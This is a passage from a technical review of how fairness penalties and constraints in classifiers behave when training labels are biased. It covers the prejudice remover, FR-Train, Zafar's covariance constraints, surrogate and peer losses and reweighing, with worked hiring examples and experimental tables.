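Suppose half of each group has a foreign degree, and the true chances of being qualified are spread evenly whatever the degree. Recruiters treat B's domestic graduates correctly but overlook 80% of its qualified foreign graduates. Across B, 40% of positive labels are still flipped to negative, and the prejudice index without a penalty is still 0.0185. But with B's weights, a foreign degree now lowers an applicant's score. As κ grows without limit, the model comes to select 70% of B's domestic graduates, none of its foreign graduates and 40% of A. This nearly equalises the two groups' selection rates but excludes everyone the recruiters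 treated unfairly.

If both groups shared one set of weights, group A's correct labels would partly offset the errors about foreign degrees. But a shared model cannot represent a real difference between the groups in how a feature relates to the outcome.

### Penalties that use labels

Kamishima's penalty treats a real difference in base rates as prejudice. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, avoid this by comparing people with the same recorded label. They use one weight vector θ, with group membership as a feature, and give each person a score θ·x. Their penalty for unequal false negative rates is:

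|average score of A's recorded positives − average score of B's recorded positives|

The penalty for unequal false positive rates applies the same formula to people whose recorded label is negative. A second version squares the differences. Both versions are convex in the weights, so any local minimum of logistic regression with these penalties is also a global minimum. However, the scores only approximate the error rates, because the error rates depend on which side of the cut-off each person falls.

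On the COMPAS data, ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 67.2% and gaps of 20 percentage points in false positive rates and 30 in false negative rates. With both squared penalties, accuracy was 66.1% and the gaps were 2 and 3 points. Bechavod and Ligett measured accuracy and the gaps against the recorded labels.

One-sided label bias distorts these penalties in the same way as it distorts measured error rates. Suppose qualified people score 1 on average and unqualified people −1 in both groups, both base rates are 50%, and a random 40% of B's qualified people are recorded as negative. The false negative penalty is correctly zero, but B's recorded negatives average −0.43 while A's average −1, so the false positive penalty is 0.57 instead of zero.

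Training can remove the false positive penalty by lowering every score in B by 0.57, but this harms B's qualified applicants and creates a false negative penalty of the same size. No uniform shift in B's scores can remove both penalties. *FairNN* (2020), which trains a neural network with an equalized odds penalty, also computes this penalty against the outcome in the dataset and has the same weakness.

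| Penalty | What it compares | Effect of random flips among B's positives |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Average predictions for each whole group | None on the formula; the likelihood is wrong |
| False negative penalty | Average scores of recorded positives | No systematic error, but fewer examples |
| False positive penalty | Average scores of recorded negatives | Penalises fair treatment of B |
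| Equalized odds penalty | Both error rates | Penalises fair treatment of B |

If only B's positives are in doubt and the base rates differ, the false negative penalty is a better choice than a label-free one.

### FR-Train and a small clean dataset

Kamishima and colleagues suggested that a small, fairly labeled dataset could help with negative legacy. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combines such a dataset with a mutual information penalty and trains a classifier against two other models, called discriminators.

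The first discriminator tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's prediction. Roh and colleagues prove that:

I(Z; Ŷ) = H(Z) + max over D of E[ln D_Z(Ŷ)]

I is the mutual information, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the group before anyone sees the prediction, and D_Z(Ŷ) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct group. If the best discriminator does no better than guessing from the groups' sizes, the mutual information is zero.

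The second discriminator receives training examples with the classifier's predictions and clean examples with their actual labels, and tries to tell them apart. The classifier has an incentive to make predictions that resemble clean labels. The full objective is:

L1 + λ1·L2 + λ2·L3

L1 is the usual loss on the recorded labels, and L2 and L3 reflect how well the first and second discriminators perform. The second discriminator's output also weights the training examples, so suspicious ones count less in L1 and L2.

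To test the method, Roh and colleagues flipped labels in one gender group, choosing the flips that would most reduce accuracy, until they had changed 10% of the training data. The next table gives accuracy on clean test data, then the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one, where 1 is parity. Adversarial debiasing uses a discriminator that predicts group membership, but no clean data. Label bias correction assumes the training labels are biased and reweights the examples.

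| Method | COMPAS, original labels | COMPAS, flipped labels | Adult, original labels | Adult, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.4%, 0.47 | 63.1%, 0.45 | 84.7%, 0.33 | 81.9%, 0.19 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 68.0%, 0.85 | 57.0%, 0.81 | 76.7%, 0.85 | 56.3%, 0.76 |
| Label bias correction | 67.1%, 0.87 | 67.1%, 0.84 | 82.5%, 0.83 | 79.2%, 0.76 |
| FR-Train | 67.6%, 0.84 | 67.0%, 0.85 | 82.4%, 0.83 | 80.9%, 0.85 |

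Adversarial debiasing lost far more accuracy than logistic regression did, even though its penalty does not use labels. On the flipped COMPAS labels, FR-Train without its second discriminator had an accuracy of 58.0%. Adding the discriminator raised this to 62.4%, and using its output as weights raised it to 67.0%. Both steps depend on the clean data.

FR-Train's advantage over label bias correction is less certain. Over ten runs on the flipped COMPAS labels, FR-Train averaged 65.3% accuracy, lower than the 67.1% in the table for label bias correction, which needs no clean data. On Adult, FR-Train averaged 79.6% accuracy with a selection ratio of 0.87, so it kept a clear lead in fairness.

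The clean dataset was 5% the size of the training data, and its labels came from paid online workers who guessed each person's income or whether each defendant would reoffend. Their combined guesses were about as accurate as a logistic regression trained on the true labels, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. FR-Train did almost as well with these guesses as with true labels. It can therefore tolerate many errors in the clean dataset, though the test does not show what happens if those errors favour the same group as the errors in the training data.

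Roh and colleagues also trained other fairness methods on the small dataset alone and reported that this was worse than using the full flipped data. Their COMPAS figures do not fully support this. A method based on linear fairness constraints was 64.7% accurate when trained only on the small dataset and 61.2% accurate when trained on the full flipped data, with the same selection ratio. An employer who can obtain a few hundred reliable labels should try training on those alone before building two discriminators.

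On synthetic data, FR-Train stayed about 80% accurate even when 40% of the training labels were flipped, while its selection ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.77. A clean dataset only 0.1% the size of the training data did harm unless λ2 was small. Roh and colleagues also offer a version for equalized odds, which replaces I(Z; Ŷ) with I(Z; Ŷ | Y), so the fairness term also uses the training labels.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

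Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test fairness penalties on deliberately corrupted labels. One exception is *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that decide which pixels belong to an object. It trained them on outlines that were less accurate for one group and scored them on more accurate ones. Some other recent work, such as *GFLC* (2025), corrects the labels instead.

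They tried a demographic parity penalty, which compares the groups' average predicted probabilities, and an equalized odds penalty computed from the biased outlines. They also tried a loss function designed to resist label noise, with no fairness term. Each cell gives the average overlap with the reference outline, as a percentage, followed by the gap between groups in percentage points:

| Images and label bias | No penalty | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Noise-resistant loss |
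|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, with half of the women's outlines too small | 93.1, 5.5 | 93.0, 5.6 | 93.0, 5.7 | 92.3, 6.6 |
| Cells, with looser outlines in tinted images | 91.2, 4.4 | 92.0, 3.4 | 91.9, 3.6 | 91.0, 3.9 |
| Skin lesions, with half of the outlines on darker skin replaced by looser ones | 81.7, 19.6 | 79.6, 13.6 | 79.8, 13.9 | 80.0, 14.6 |

The penalties didn't help with the faces and helped slightly with the cells. For skin lesions, they narrowed the gap by about six points but reduced the average overlap. The noise-resistant loss narrowed that gap almost as much, so the fairness terms may account for little of the improvement. Equalizing average probabilities also doesn't determine where a boundary should lie, just as it didn't help B's foreign graduates.

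Parikh and colleagues did better with a model that learns a separate labeling style for each group and then applies the more reliable group's style to everyone. On faces, this reduced the gap to 0.5 points and raised the average overlap to 96.8%. The equivalent for the prejudice remover would be to score B with A's weights, which would give the best rule in both hiring examples. This approach would fail if the features meant different things in the two groups, or if the developer trusted the wrong group's labels.

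## Linear fairness constraints for logistic regression and support vector machines

The prejudice remover gives each group its own weights, and its objective has local minima. A simpler design uses one set of weights θ for everyone and constrains θ during training. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) then select anyone whose score θ·x is at least zero.

### The covariance constraint

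Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, aimed at the "80% rule", a guideline used in the United States under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Selection rates are awkward to optimise because they jump when an applicant crosses the cut-off and otherwise ignore small changes in the weights. The paper limits the covariance between group and score instead:

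−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ ≤ c

Here z is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, z̄ is the average of z, and N is the number of training examples. With two groups, the middle term equals r(1 − r) times the difference between B's average score and A's. A fixed c therefore allows a larger difference when one group is small. With c = 0.02, the averages may differ by up to 0.125 if B makes up 20% of the data and by up to 0.42 if it makes up 5%.

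The covariance is linear in θ, so the permitted weights lie between two parallel planes, which form a convex region. With labels coded as 1 and −1, logistic regression minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), and an SVM minimises:

‖θ‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ θ·xᵢ)

The second term is the hinge loss, and C sets its importance relative to the penalty on large weights. Both losses are convex, so adding the linear constraint creates no local minima that aren't global. Kernel SVMs, which produce curved boundaries by comparing pairs of examples, can use the same constraint on their scores.

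The constraint does not use the labels, so wrong labels affect the classifier only through the loss. Zafar and colleagues recommend the constraint when past decisions may be biased, assuming the labels still carry some information about the truth.

To see what this can achieve, suppose that recruiters mislabel 60% of B's qualified members among the 900 applicants from earlier, with η = 0.2, and that postcode is added as a feature. In B, 90% of people live in the north, compared with 10% in A, and postcode has no bearing on who is qualified. Only 41% of the strong files from the north carry a positive label. Logistic regression with one weight for the file and one for the postcode gives these applicants a 44% chance of a positive label and rejects them. A lightly regularised SVM also rejects them. The error rate on clean labels is 31%.

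Setting c = 0 fixes the problem. The groups have equal shares of strong files, so their average scores can match only if the weight on postcode is zero. Across both postcodes, 64% of strong files have a positive label, so both models select them, and the error rate falls to 20%, the lowest possible.

The constraint helps here by removing a proxy for group membership. If the two groups have the same average features, any weights satisfy the constraint, so it has no effect. A shared model then pools B's wrong labels with A's correct ones. With a continuous range of true probabilities, this pooling gives everyone the cut-off of 1/[2(1 − rν)] that equal opportunity and demographic parity produced earlier. The constraint also does not restrict the weight on a foreign degree if such degrees are equally common in both groups, even when recruiters overlook only B's foreign graduates.

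Equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates. If one member of a group scores 9 and nine score −1, the average is 0, the same as in a group where half score 1 and half score −1, but the selection rates are 10% and 50%. Zafar and colleagues observed that lowering c brought selection rates closer together on the Adult and Bank marketing datasets, but they did not derive this relationship. Their classifiers performed slightly better than the prejudice remover on Adult and slightly worse on Bank. On Bank, the constrained classifiers closed the gap in selection rates only by rejecting more people from the favoured group, A. If the labels were biased, this would harm A without helping B.

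The paper also offers a version that minimises the covariance while limiting the loss to (1 + γ) times its unconstrained minimum. It is meant for employers who must justify any drop in accuracy. With biased labels, however, the limit keeps the classifier close to the recruiters' mistakes. In the postcode example, removing the postcode weight entirely from logistic regression requires a γ of about 7%, even though it reduces the true error rate by a third.

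### Disparate mistreatment

The companion paper, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, replaces equal selection rates with equal error rates. It uses the term "disparate mistreatment" for a difference in error rates between groups. The new constraint limits the covariance between group and:

g = min(0, y θ·x)

This quantity, g, is zero for a correct prediction and minus the absolute value of the score for an error. To target false positives, the formula also sets g to zero for everyone with a positive label. To target false negatives, it sets g to zero for everyone with a negative label.

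The resulting constraint is not convex, because g is concave in the weights and the covariance multiplies it by positive numbers in one group and negative numbers in the other. Zafar and colleagues call g convex, but this does not affect their method. They use a convex-concave procedure, which repeatedly replaces the part that makes the constraint non-convex with a linear approximation and solves the resulting convex problem. The procedure is usually fast, but it can stop at a local optimum.

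Labels now decide whose errors count. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50% and a classifier treats them identically. Qualified people it rejects fall below zero by an amount that averages 0.2 over all qualified people. Unqualified people it selects exceed zero by an amount that averages 0.2 over all unqualified people. For qualified people it selects, the corresponding average is 1. The constraint compares these totals per group member:

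| | A | B, correct labels | B, 40% of positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, average depth per member | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| False positives, average depth per member | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The flipped labels make B look favoured on both measures, so either constraint pushes training to lower B's scores relative to A's. B's false positive figure rises because the overlooked applicants count as mistakes when the classifier selects them. Its false negative figure falls because the paper's formula averages over the whole group, and B now has fewer recorded positives. Averaging over recorded positives alone would give 0.2 in both groups and remove this distortion, but no similar change would fix the false positive measure.

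Zafar and colleagues recommend these constraints only where one can establish whether past decisions were correct, and prefer equal selection rates otherwise. But in their test on real data, they treat the arrest-based labels in COMPAS as ground truth.

### Equal opportunity as a right angle

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, found a convex substitute for equal opportunity. They require the average score of the recorded positives to be the same in both groups, which is the quantity that Bechavod and Ligett penalise. Let u_A and u_B be the average feature vectors of the recorded positives in each group. The constraint is then:

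|θ·(u_A − u_B)| ≤ ε

When ε = 0, the weights must be orthogonal to the line joining the two averages. A kernel SVM can impose the same condition without computing the averages explicitly, because θ·u_A is the average score of A's recorded positives.

For a linear model with ε = 0, the constraint amounts to preprocessing. Write u for u_A − u_B, and let i be the feature in which u is largest in absolute value. Replace every other feature xⱼ with:

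xⱼ − xᵢ uⱼ/uᵢ

Then drop feature i. Any linear model trained on the new features satisfies the constraint. (The printed formula has the ratio upside down, but the derivation just before it gives this version.)

Equal average scores again only approximate equal rates. Donini and colleagues show that the gap in true positive rates on the training data is at most half the difference in average scores plus a term that measures how far the scores are, on average, from 1 or −1. On recorded labels, with group membership left out of the features, their linear SVM reduced the gap on COMPAS from 13 to 7 percentage points and kept accuracy at 73%. On Adult, the gap fell from 10 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 78% to 75%.

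Label bias affects this constraint only if it moves the averages. Suppose 400 qualified members of B took a test, and 100 of them scored each of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Recruiters mislabel 160 of them, either at random or by overlooking mostly the weaker candidates:

| Test result | Qualified | Still positive, random flips (expected) | Still positive, weaker candidates overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
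| 4 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6.33 |

Random flips leave the average at 5 in expectation, but it rises to 6.33 when recruiters overlook B's weaker candidates. If A's qualified members also average 5 and the groups match on every other feature, the test result is then the only nonzero component of u. With ε = 0, a model that does not use group membership must give the test a weight of zero and so lose what may be its best predictor. A model that uses group membership can keep the test, but to satisfy the equal opportunity constraint it must deduct the equivalent of 1.33 test points from every member of B, because recruiters overlooked the group's weaker candidates.

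Even random flips can cause trouble when ε is zero, because the constraint depends on the direction of u and not on its length. In the random case, the average of the 240 remaining positives will typically differ from 5 by about 0.09. If the groups' true averages are identical, u consists only of such chance differences, and the model cannot use the direction in which they point. A small positive ε prevents this. Including group membership as a feature also reduces the problem, since a small adjustment to its weight can offset the difference.

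Flipping the labels of B's unqualified members from negative to positive is worse, because it pulls u_B towards the average of the unqualified even when the flips are random.

### Logistic loss and hinge loss on wrong labels

The fairness constraints do not protect the loss from biased labels. The logistic and support-vector losses both depend on the margin, which is the product of the recorded label and the score. The margin is negative when the classifier disagrees with the label. In the table below, "pull" is the amount by which the loss falls per unit increase in the margin, so it measures how strongly an example influences the weights.

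| Margin | Logistic loss | Logistic pull | Hinge loss | Hinge pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 6 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

An outstanding applicant with a score of 5 and a wrong label has a margin of −5. This example has about as much influence on training as any example can, and that influence doesn't fade however obvious the mistake is. A correctly labeled applicant with the same score has no influence under hinge loss and almost none under logistic loss, where it takes 148 of them to balance one mislabeled applicant. Training therefore lowers scores across the whole region until the correct labels regain enough influence.

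If the model can fit each kind of applicant separately, this shrinkage is harmless as long as most labels of each kind are right. Logistic regression learns the share of positive labels, and an SVM learns which label is in the majority, so both change their decision where that share is one half. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the link between this share and the true probability p:

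recorded probability = (1 − ε+ − ε−)p + ε−

Equal flip rates keep the cut-off at p = 0.5. One-sided flips raise it, by the same amount for both losses.

Logistic regression is easier than an SVM to correct after training on biased labels. Suppose 25% of B's positives are flipped to negative and a model fitted to B learns the recorded probabilities accurately. An applicant with a true chance of 60% then gets a prediction of 45%. A developer who knows the flip rate can lower the cut-off from 50% to 37.5% and select that applicant. An ideal SVM gives this applicant −1, the same score as someone with a true chance of 10%, so the developer has to correct the labels or their weights before training.

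A linear model often cannot fit each kind of applicant separately, and then even symmetric noise can defeat both losses. Consider 350 applicants for whom a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 1 on a test would make no errors. A random 20% of labels in each row are wrong:

| Test result | True label | Recorded positive | Recorded negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unqualified | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | Qualified | 80 | 20 |
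| 10 | Qualified | 40 | 10 |

The perfect rule still makes the fewest errors on these records, 70. But an SVM without regularisation gives the applicants with a result of 1 a score of −0.8, and logistic regression gives them a 43% chance, so both reject all 100 of them. This happens because of the ten mislabeled applicants with a result of 10. A line that scored −1 at a result of 0 and 1 at a result of 1 would score 19 at a result of 10, and each of the ten would add 20 to the hinge loss. Training reduces this loss by flattening the line.

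The earlier guarantee for symmetric flips concerns the number of errors and does not carry over to convex losses. Practitioners use convex losses partly because, as Diochnos explains, finding the classifier with the fewest recorded errors can be computationally intractable even for simple families of rules. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that for a broad class of smooth convex losses, including the logistic, and for any symmetric flip rate between zero and one half, some perfectly separable dataset makes the resulting linear classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

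Regularisation can help. When C is very small, every example lies inside the SVM's margin and has the same pull, so the solution is:

θ = (C/2) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Symmetric flips at rate e multiply this sum by 1 − 2e in expectation, which leaves every decision unchanged. In the example, with a constant added as a second feature, the score is proportional to 600 × result − 50 on clean labels and 360 × result − 30 on noisy ones. Both select everyone with a result of 1 or more. However, the classifier is crude and may be inaccurate even on clean data. Strong regularisation also does not correct one-sided bias, because each flip of a positive label subtracts twice that person's features from the sum and shifts the weights against similar people. When regularisation is very weak, as in a kernel SVM with a very large C, the boundary can bend around individual mislabeled examples.

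In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained a support vector machine to recognise seven families of malware. Its accuracy, initially about 96%, barely changed until they had randomly flipped more than 60% of the training labels. The correct label can still be the most common one at that rate if the errors are spread over the other six classes. We can infer little from this about hiring or lending decisions, which have two classes, because the wrong label becomes the more common one once more than 50% of labels are flipped.

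### Distributionally robust versions

Distributionally robust training chooses the classifier that performs best in the worst case over a set of distributions close to the training data. Whether it protects against label bias depends on whether that set contains the distribution with correct labels.

Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, apply the idea to an SVM with an equal opportunity constraint. They measure the distance between two examples as:

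‖x − x′‖ + κ_A|a − a′| + κ_Y|y − y′|

Here a is group membership, and the κ terms set the penalties for changing the group or the label. An adversary may move each training example a distance of up to ρ. In the main model, both penalties are infinite, so the adversary can change only the features. The worst-case hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − y θ·x + ρ‖θ‖), where the norm of θ depends on how the model measures distances between features. This makes the classifier more robust to small errors in the features but treats every label as correct.

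The paper's fairness constraint also uses hinge functions, averaged over each group's recorded positives. Like Donini and colleagues' averages, these are stable when B's positives are flipped at random, but not when recruiters overlook particular kinds of candidate. Moving features can partly represent such errors. But in the test example, recovering the true spread of results among B's qualified members would require ρ = 4 on a scale from 2 to 8, which is probably too large to leave a useful classifier.

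An extended model assigns label changes a finite distance and limits the share of examples whose group or label may change. Since the labels are 1 and −1, a flip covers a distance of 2κ_Y and is possible only if ρ is at least that large. But the model also fixes the proportion of each combination of group and label at its recorded value. Suppose B has 500 qualified members and only 300 of them carry positive labels. Every distribution in the set then has 300 positives in B, so the set excludes the correct one no matter how many flips the developer allows. The set covers errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of false positives and false negatives in B, but not one-sided bias. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto also describe a version that relaxes the fixed proportions but takes more computation, and they do not use it in their main experiments.

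Those experiments assume correct labels. With 300 training examples, the average accuracies and gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Adult | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, no constraint | 80%, 11 | 80%, 15 | 64%, 23 |
| Donini and colleagues | 79%, 7 | 80%, 12 | 56%, 12 |
| Robust fair logistic regression | 79%, 6 | 78%, 3 | 57%, 9 |
| Fair SVM, not robust | 79%, 3 | 80%, 12 | 57%, 11 |
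| Robust fair SVM | 79%, 3 | 79%, 6 | 56%, 6 |

Robustness reduced the gap on two of the three datasets with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that it helps when training data are scarce. The robust logistic regression, an earlier method, also assumes that the labels are correct.

A set wide enough to include one-sided flips would also include many errors that never happened, such as flips that favour B. Worst-case training would guard against all of them, but a developer who suspects label bias usually suspects it in a particular direction and can correct for it directly.

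### Evidence from corrupted labels

The main experiments in all four papers on linear constraints use the original labels for both training and testing. They show that the constraints reduce recorded unfairness, but they don't measure how accuracy and fairness on clean labels change as ν rises. The predictions above about one-sided and feature-dependent flips therefore come from calculation.

In the FR-Train experiments, the method with linear fairness constraints was about two percentage points less accurate than ordinary logistic regression on the flipped COMPAS labels. But those flips were chosen to do damage, unlike recruiters' random oversights, and the result does not separate the effect of the constraint from that of the loss. A direct test would train logistic regression and an SVM on the same one-sided flips, with and without each constraint, and score all the models on clean labels.

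## Methods that model the label errors

The methods described so far do not model the label errors. A developer can add such a model, usually a pair of flip rates for each group, and use it to correct the loss, the fairness constraint, the weights of the training examples or the labels.

### Correcting the loss

Wang and colleagues adapt a surrogate loss that Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013 for ordinary classification. Let ℓ1 be a person's loss if the label is positive and ℓ0 the loss if it is negative. With the flip rates of the person's group, the surrogate is:

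loss for a recorded positive = [(1 − ε−)ℓ1 − ε+ℓ0] / (1 − ε+ − ε−)

loss for a recorded negative = [(1 − ε+)ℓ0 − ε−ℓ1] / (1 − ε+ − ε−)

Averaged over the random flips, the surrogate loss equals the loss on the correct label. Among the 900 applicants from earlier, recruiters mislabel half of B's qualified members, so a recorded positive in B has the loss 2ℓ1 − ℓ0, while a recorded negative keeps the ordinary loss ℓ0. If the loss counts errors, rejecting a recorded positive gives a loss of 2 and selecting one gives −1, a difference of 3. Reweighing also multiplied B's positives by 3, so B's strong files get the same weights as before, 180 for selection and 90 against. The margin of 90 is the same as with correct labels. Unlike reweighing, the surrogate loss does not rely on equal base rates, but it does require knowing ν.

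When the flip rates are high, the divisor is small, and chance patterns in a small dataset have a large effect on training. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the rates for men in the Adult data are 0.55 and 0.35, so the divisor is 0.1 and a man recorded as positive has the loss 6.5ℓ1 − 5.5ℓ0. The corrected logistic loss is still convex, because it equals the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the score. The corrected hinge loss is not convex, so a support vector machine can get stuck in a local minimum. Neither loss has a lower limit on a single example, so a very flexible model can keep reducing its loss forever by pushing that person's score to an extreme.

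Their second correction is the group-weighted peer loss. For person i, the peer loss is:

ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ) − ω·ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹₖ)

Here j and k are two other randomly drawn members of the same group, and ω is a weight. The second term measures how much predictions and labels would disagree by chance, so a classifier gains less by favouring the more common label. Dividing by 1 − ε+ − ε− puts groups with different noise on the same scale.

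For group B in the example, the right ω is 1. Selecting the strong files disagrees with 35% of the records, compared with 50% expected by chance. Dividing the difference of −15 points by 0.5 gives a score of −30 points. Rejecting everyone disagrees with 25% of the records, the same rate as expected by chance, so its score is zero. On clean labels, the error rates are 20% for selecting the strong files and 50% for rejecting everyone, which is also a difference of 30 points.

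Peer loss is attractive because it seems to need only the sum of the two flip rates. That is true when half the group is truly positive. In general, the formula for the right weight simplifies to:

ω = (ε+ − ε−) / (1 − 2 × share recorded as positive)

This requires the difference between the rates, which, together with their sum, determines both rates. Wang and colleagues instead tuned ω on part of the training data, and 0.3 worked best on Adult.

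### Correcting the constraint

Both methods also try to correct the measured error rates in the fairness constraint, but they derive the corrections from the faulty Lemma 1. In the earlier example, the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group, and 40% of B's positives are flipped. B's measured true positive rate of 80% is already correct, but the surrogate constraint changes it to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 37% = 63%, so training would raise B's true positive rate above A's.

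Inverting the mixture formulas gives each correct rate as a fixed weighted sum of the measured rates, so the correction would fit into the reductions approach just as easily.

### Estimating the flip rates

A developer rarely knows the flip rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them with confident learning, which works separately on each group:

1. Train a preliminary classifier on the recorded labels.
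2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it among people recorded with that label. This average is the threshold.
3. Count a person as truly positive or negative if the predicted probability of that label reaches its threshold.
4. Compare these presumed true labels with the recorded ones to get ε+ and ε−.

The method can count the irreducible randomness η as label error. In the 900-person example, A's labels are all correct, and an accurate preliminary classifier gives people with strong files an 80% chance of being qualified and people with weak files a 20% chance. Both thresholds are 68%, so the method treats everyone with a strong file as qualified and everyone with a weak file as unqualified. It therefore estimates flip rates of 20% in both directions for A. For B it estimates ε+ = 0.6 and ε− = 0.1, but the true rates are 0.5 and 0.

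Minimizing the surrogate loss with these estimates still selects the right applicants, because the example leaves a wide margin for error. Wang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the estimated rates increase the surrogate loss only slightly. But they assume that enough data will make the errors small, and in this example the estimates stay wrong with any amount of data.

Wang and colleagues also ran both corrections, with estimated rates, on the original labels of two datasets. On Adult, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the surrogate loss and 81.2% with peer loss, and the largest gap in error rates between groups rose from 0.5 percentage points to 3.5 and 3.8, respectively. On COMPAS, accuracy fell slightly and the gap narrowed. They suggest that the COMPAS labels may contain more human bias, but the results are weak evidence for this because they measured the gap against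 the same labels.

### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues tested both corrections on the five corrupted data sources described earlier, using logistic regression and again the reductions approach with equalized odds. Each cell gives the average accuracy on clean test labels over five runs, then the largest gap in true or false positive rates, in percentage points:

| Data | No correction | Surrogate, known rates | Surrogate, estimated rates | Peer, known rates | Peer, estimated rates |
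|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.1%, 8.4 | 81.2%, 1.5 | 76.0%, 1.4 | 77.0%, 1.2 | 75.1%, 1.7 |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 60.7%, 3.0 | 61.7%, 0.5 | 62.3%, 0.4 | 63.8%, 1.8 | 65.3%, 1.1 |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 53.7%, 12.9 | 65.7%, 0.9 | 58.8%, 2.5 | 60.3%, 1.4 | 57.6%, 1.4 |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 52.2%, 7.2 | 53.1%, 4.8 | 55.4%, 7.8 | 55.6%, 2.1 | 52.7%, 0.7 |
| German credit | 70.5%, 2.7 | 68.5%, 11.8 | 71.5%, 11.1 | 70.0%, 0.0 | 70.5%, 1.6 |
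| Law school | 90.2%, 2.7 | 90.3%, 0.4 | 89.9%, 2.0 | 90.3%, 0.0 | 90.3%, 0.6 |

On Adult, with known flip rates, the surrogate loss reduced the gap from 8.36 points to 1.46, and peer loss reduced it to 1.18. The gap with clean labels was 0.47 points. The best accuracy result was on the four-group COMPAS arrest data, where the surrogate loss with known flip rates nearly matched the 66.0% achieved with clean labels.

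Some of the small gaps mean little, because a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone satisfies equalized odds perfectly. About 76% of people in the Adult data have low incomes, so peer loss was hardly more accurate there than predicting a low income for everyone. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good credit risks, and peer loss was 70.0% accurate with a gap of exactly zero.

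On German credit, the surrogate loss did worse than no correction: the gap was 11.79 points with it and 2.68 without. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's size, which is fewer than 1,000 people. The divisor of 0.1 for men would make that problem worse.

The faulty constraints may have done less harm here than in the example above. The label noise on Adult is so heavy that even a good classifier's measured true and false positive rates are close together. The peer constraint's estimate of the true positive rate therefore stays within about two percentage points of the group's selection rate. This makes the constraint close to demographic parity, which wrong labels cannot distort.

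Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, turn peer loss into a method called B-FARL, which has no explicit fairness constraint. Its loss for a person in group z is:

c_z · (loss on the recorded label) − d_z · (average loss over all labels recorded in the group)

Training updates the weights c and d along with the classifier, so the developer does not need to supply flip rates. But it updates the weights to lower the same loss on the same biased data. Shrinking c or enlarging d lowers that loss whether or not the classifier improves, so the developer cannot tell from the updates which labels are wrong. The theory also assumes that features are independent of group membership, which rules out proxies such as postcode.

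Zhang and colleagues tested B-FARL on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets after adding label bias and removing some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples. B-FARL generally had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on clean test labels, though its results on Adult were close to those of group-weighted peer loss. B-FARL trained in under a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for peer loss.

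### Errors in the group attribute

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, address errors in recorded group membership and treat the labels as correct. Suppose a share a of the people recorded in group A belong to B, and a share b of those recorded in B belong to A. If the errors ignore features and labels, then for demographic parity:

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

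A developer who will accept a true gap of 10 points should therefore set the tolerance to 7 points if a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. A tolerance of zero needs no adjustment. The same rule holds for equal opportunity, with a and b measured among people with positive labels.

Lamy and colleagues tested the adjusted tolerance on COMPAS with the reductions approach, after flipping the recorded race of 15% of people. It kept the true gap close to the target, while the unadjusted tolerance allowed a much larger gap. Guessing each person's true group before training reduced accuracy more. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) extends constraint correction to several attributes with more than two values.

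Changing the tolerance cannot do the same for wrong labels. When 40% of B's positives are flipped, a perfect classifier has a measured false positive rate gap of 29 points. A tolerance wide enough to allow that gap would also allow classifiers that are unfair on the true labels.

### Reweighing until the classifier is fair

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, do not ask for flip rates. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion and that a biased labeller stays as close to the truth as the bias allows. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For demographic parity, this implies:

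recorded odds of a positive label = true odds × a constant for the group

The correction gives each group its own number W, which starts at 1. Recorded positives in the group get the weight W/(1 + W), and recorded negatives get 1/(1 + W). The algorithm trains a classifier, raises W for groups with too few positive predictions, lowers it for groups with too many, and trains again. In the 900-person example, the classifier begins to select B's strong files once B's W passes 1.5. It then satisfies parity, so W stops changing.

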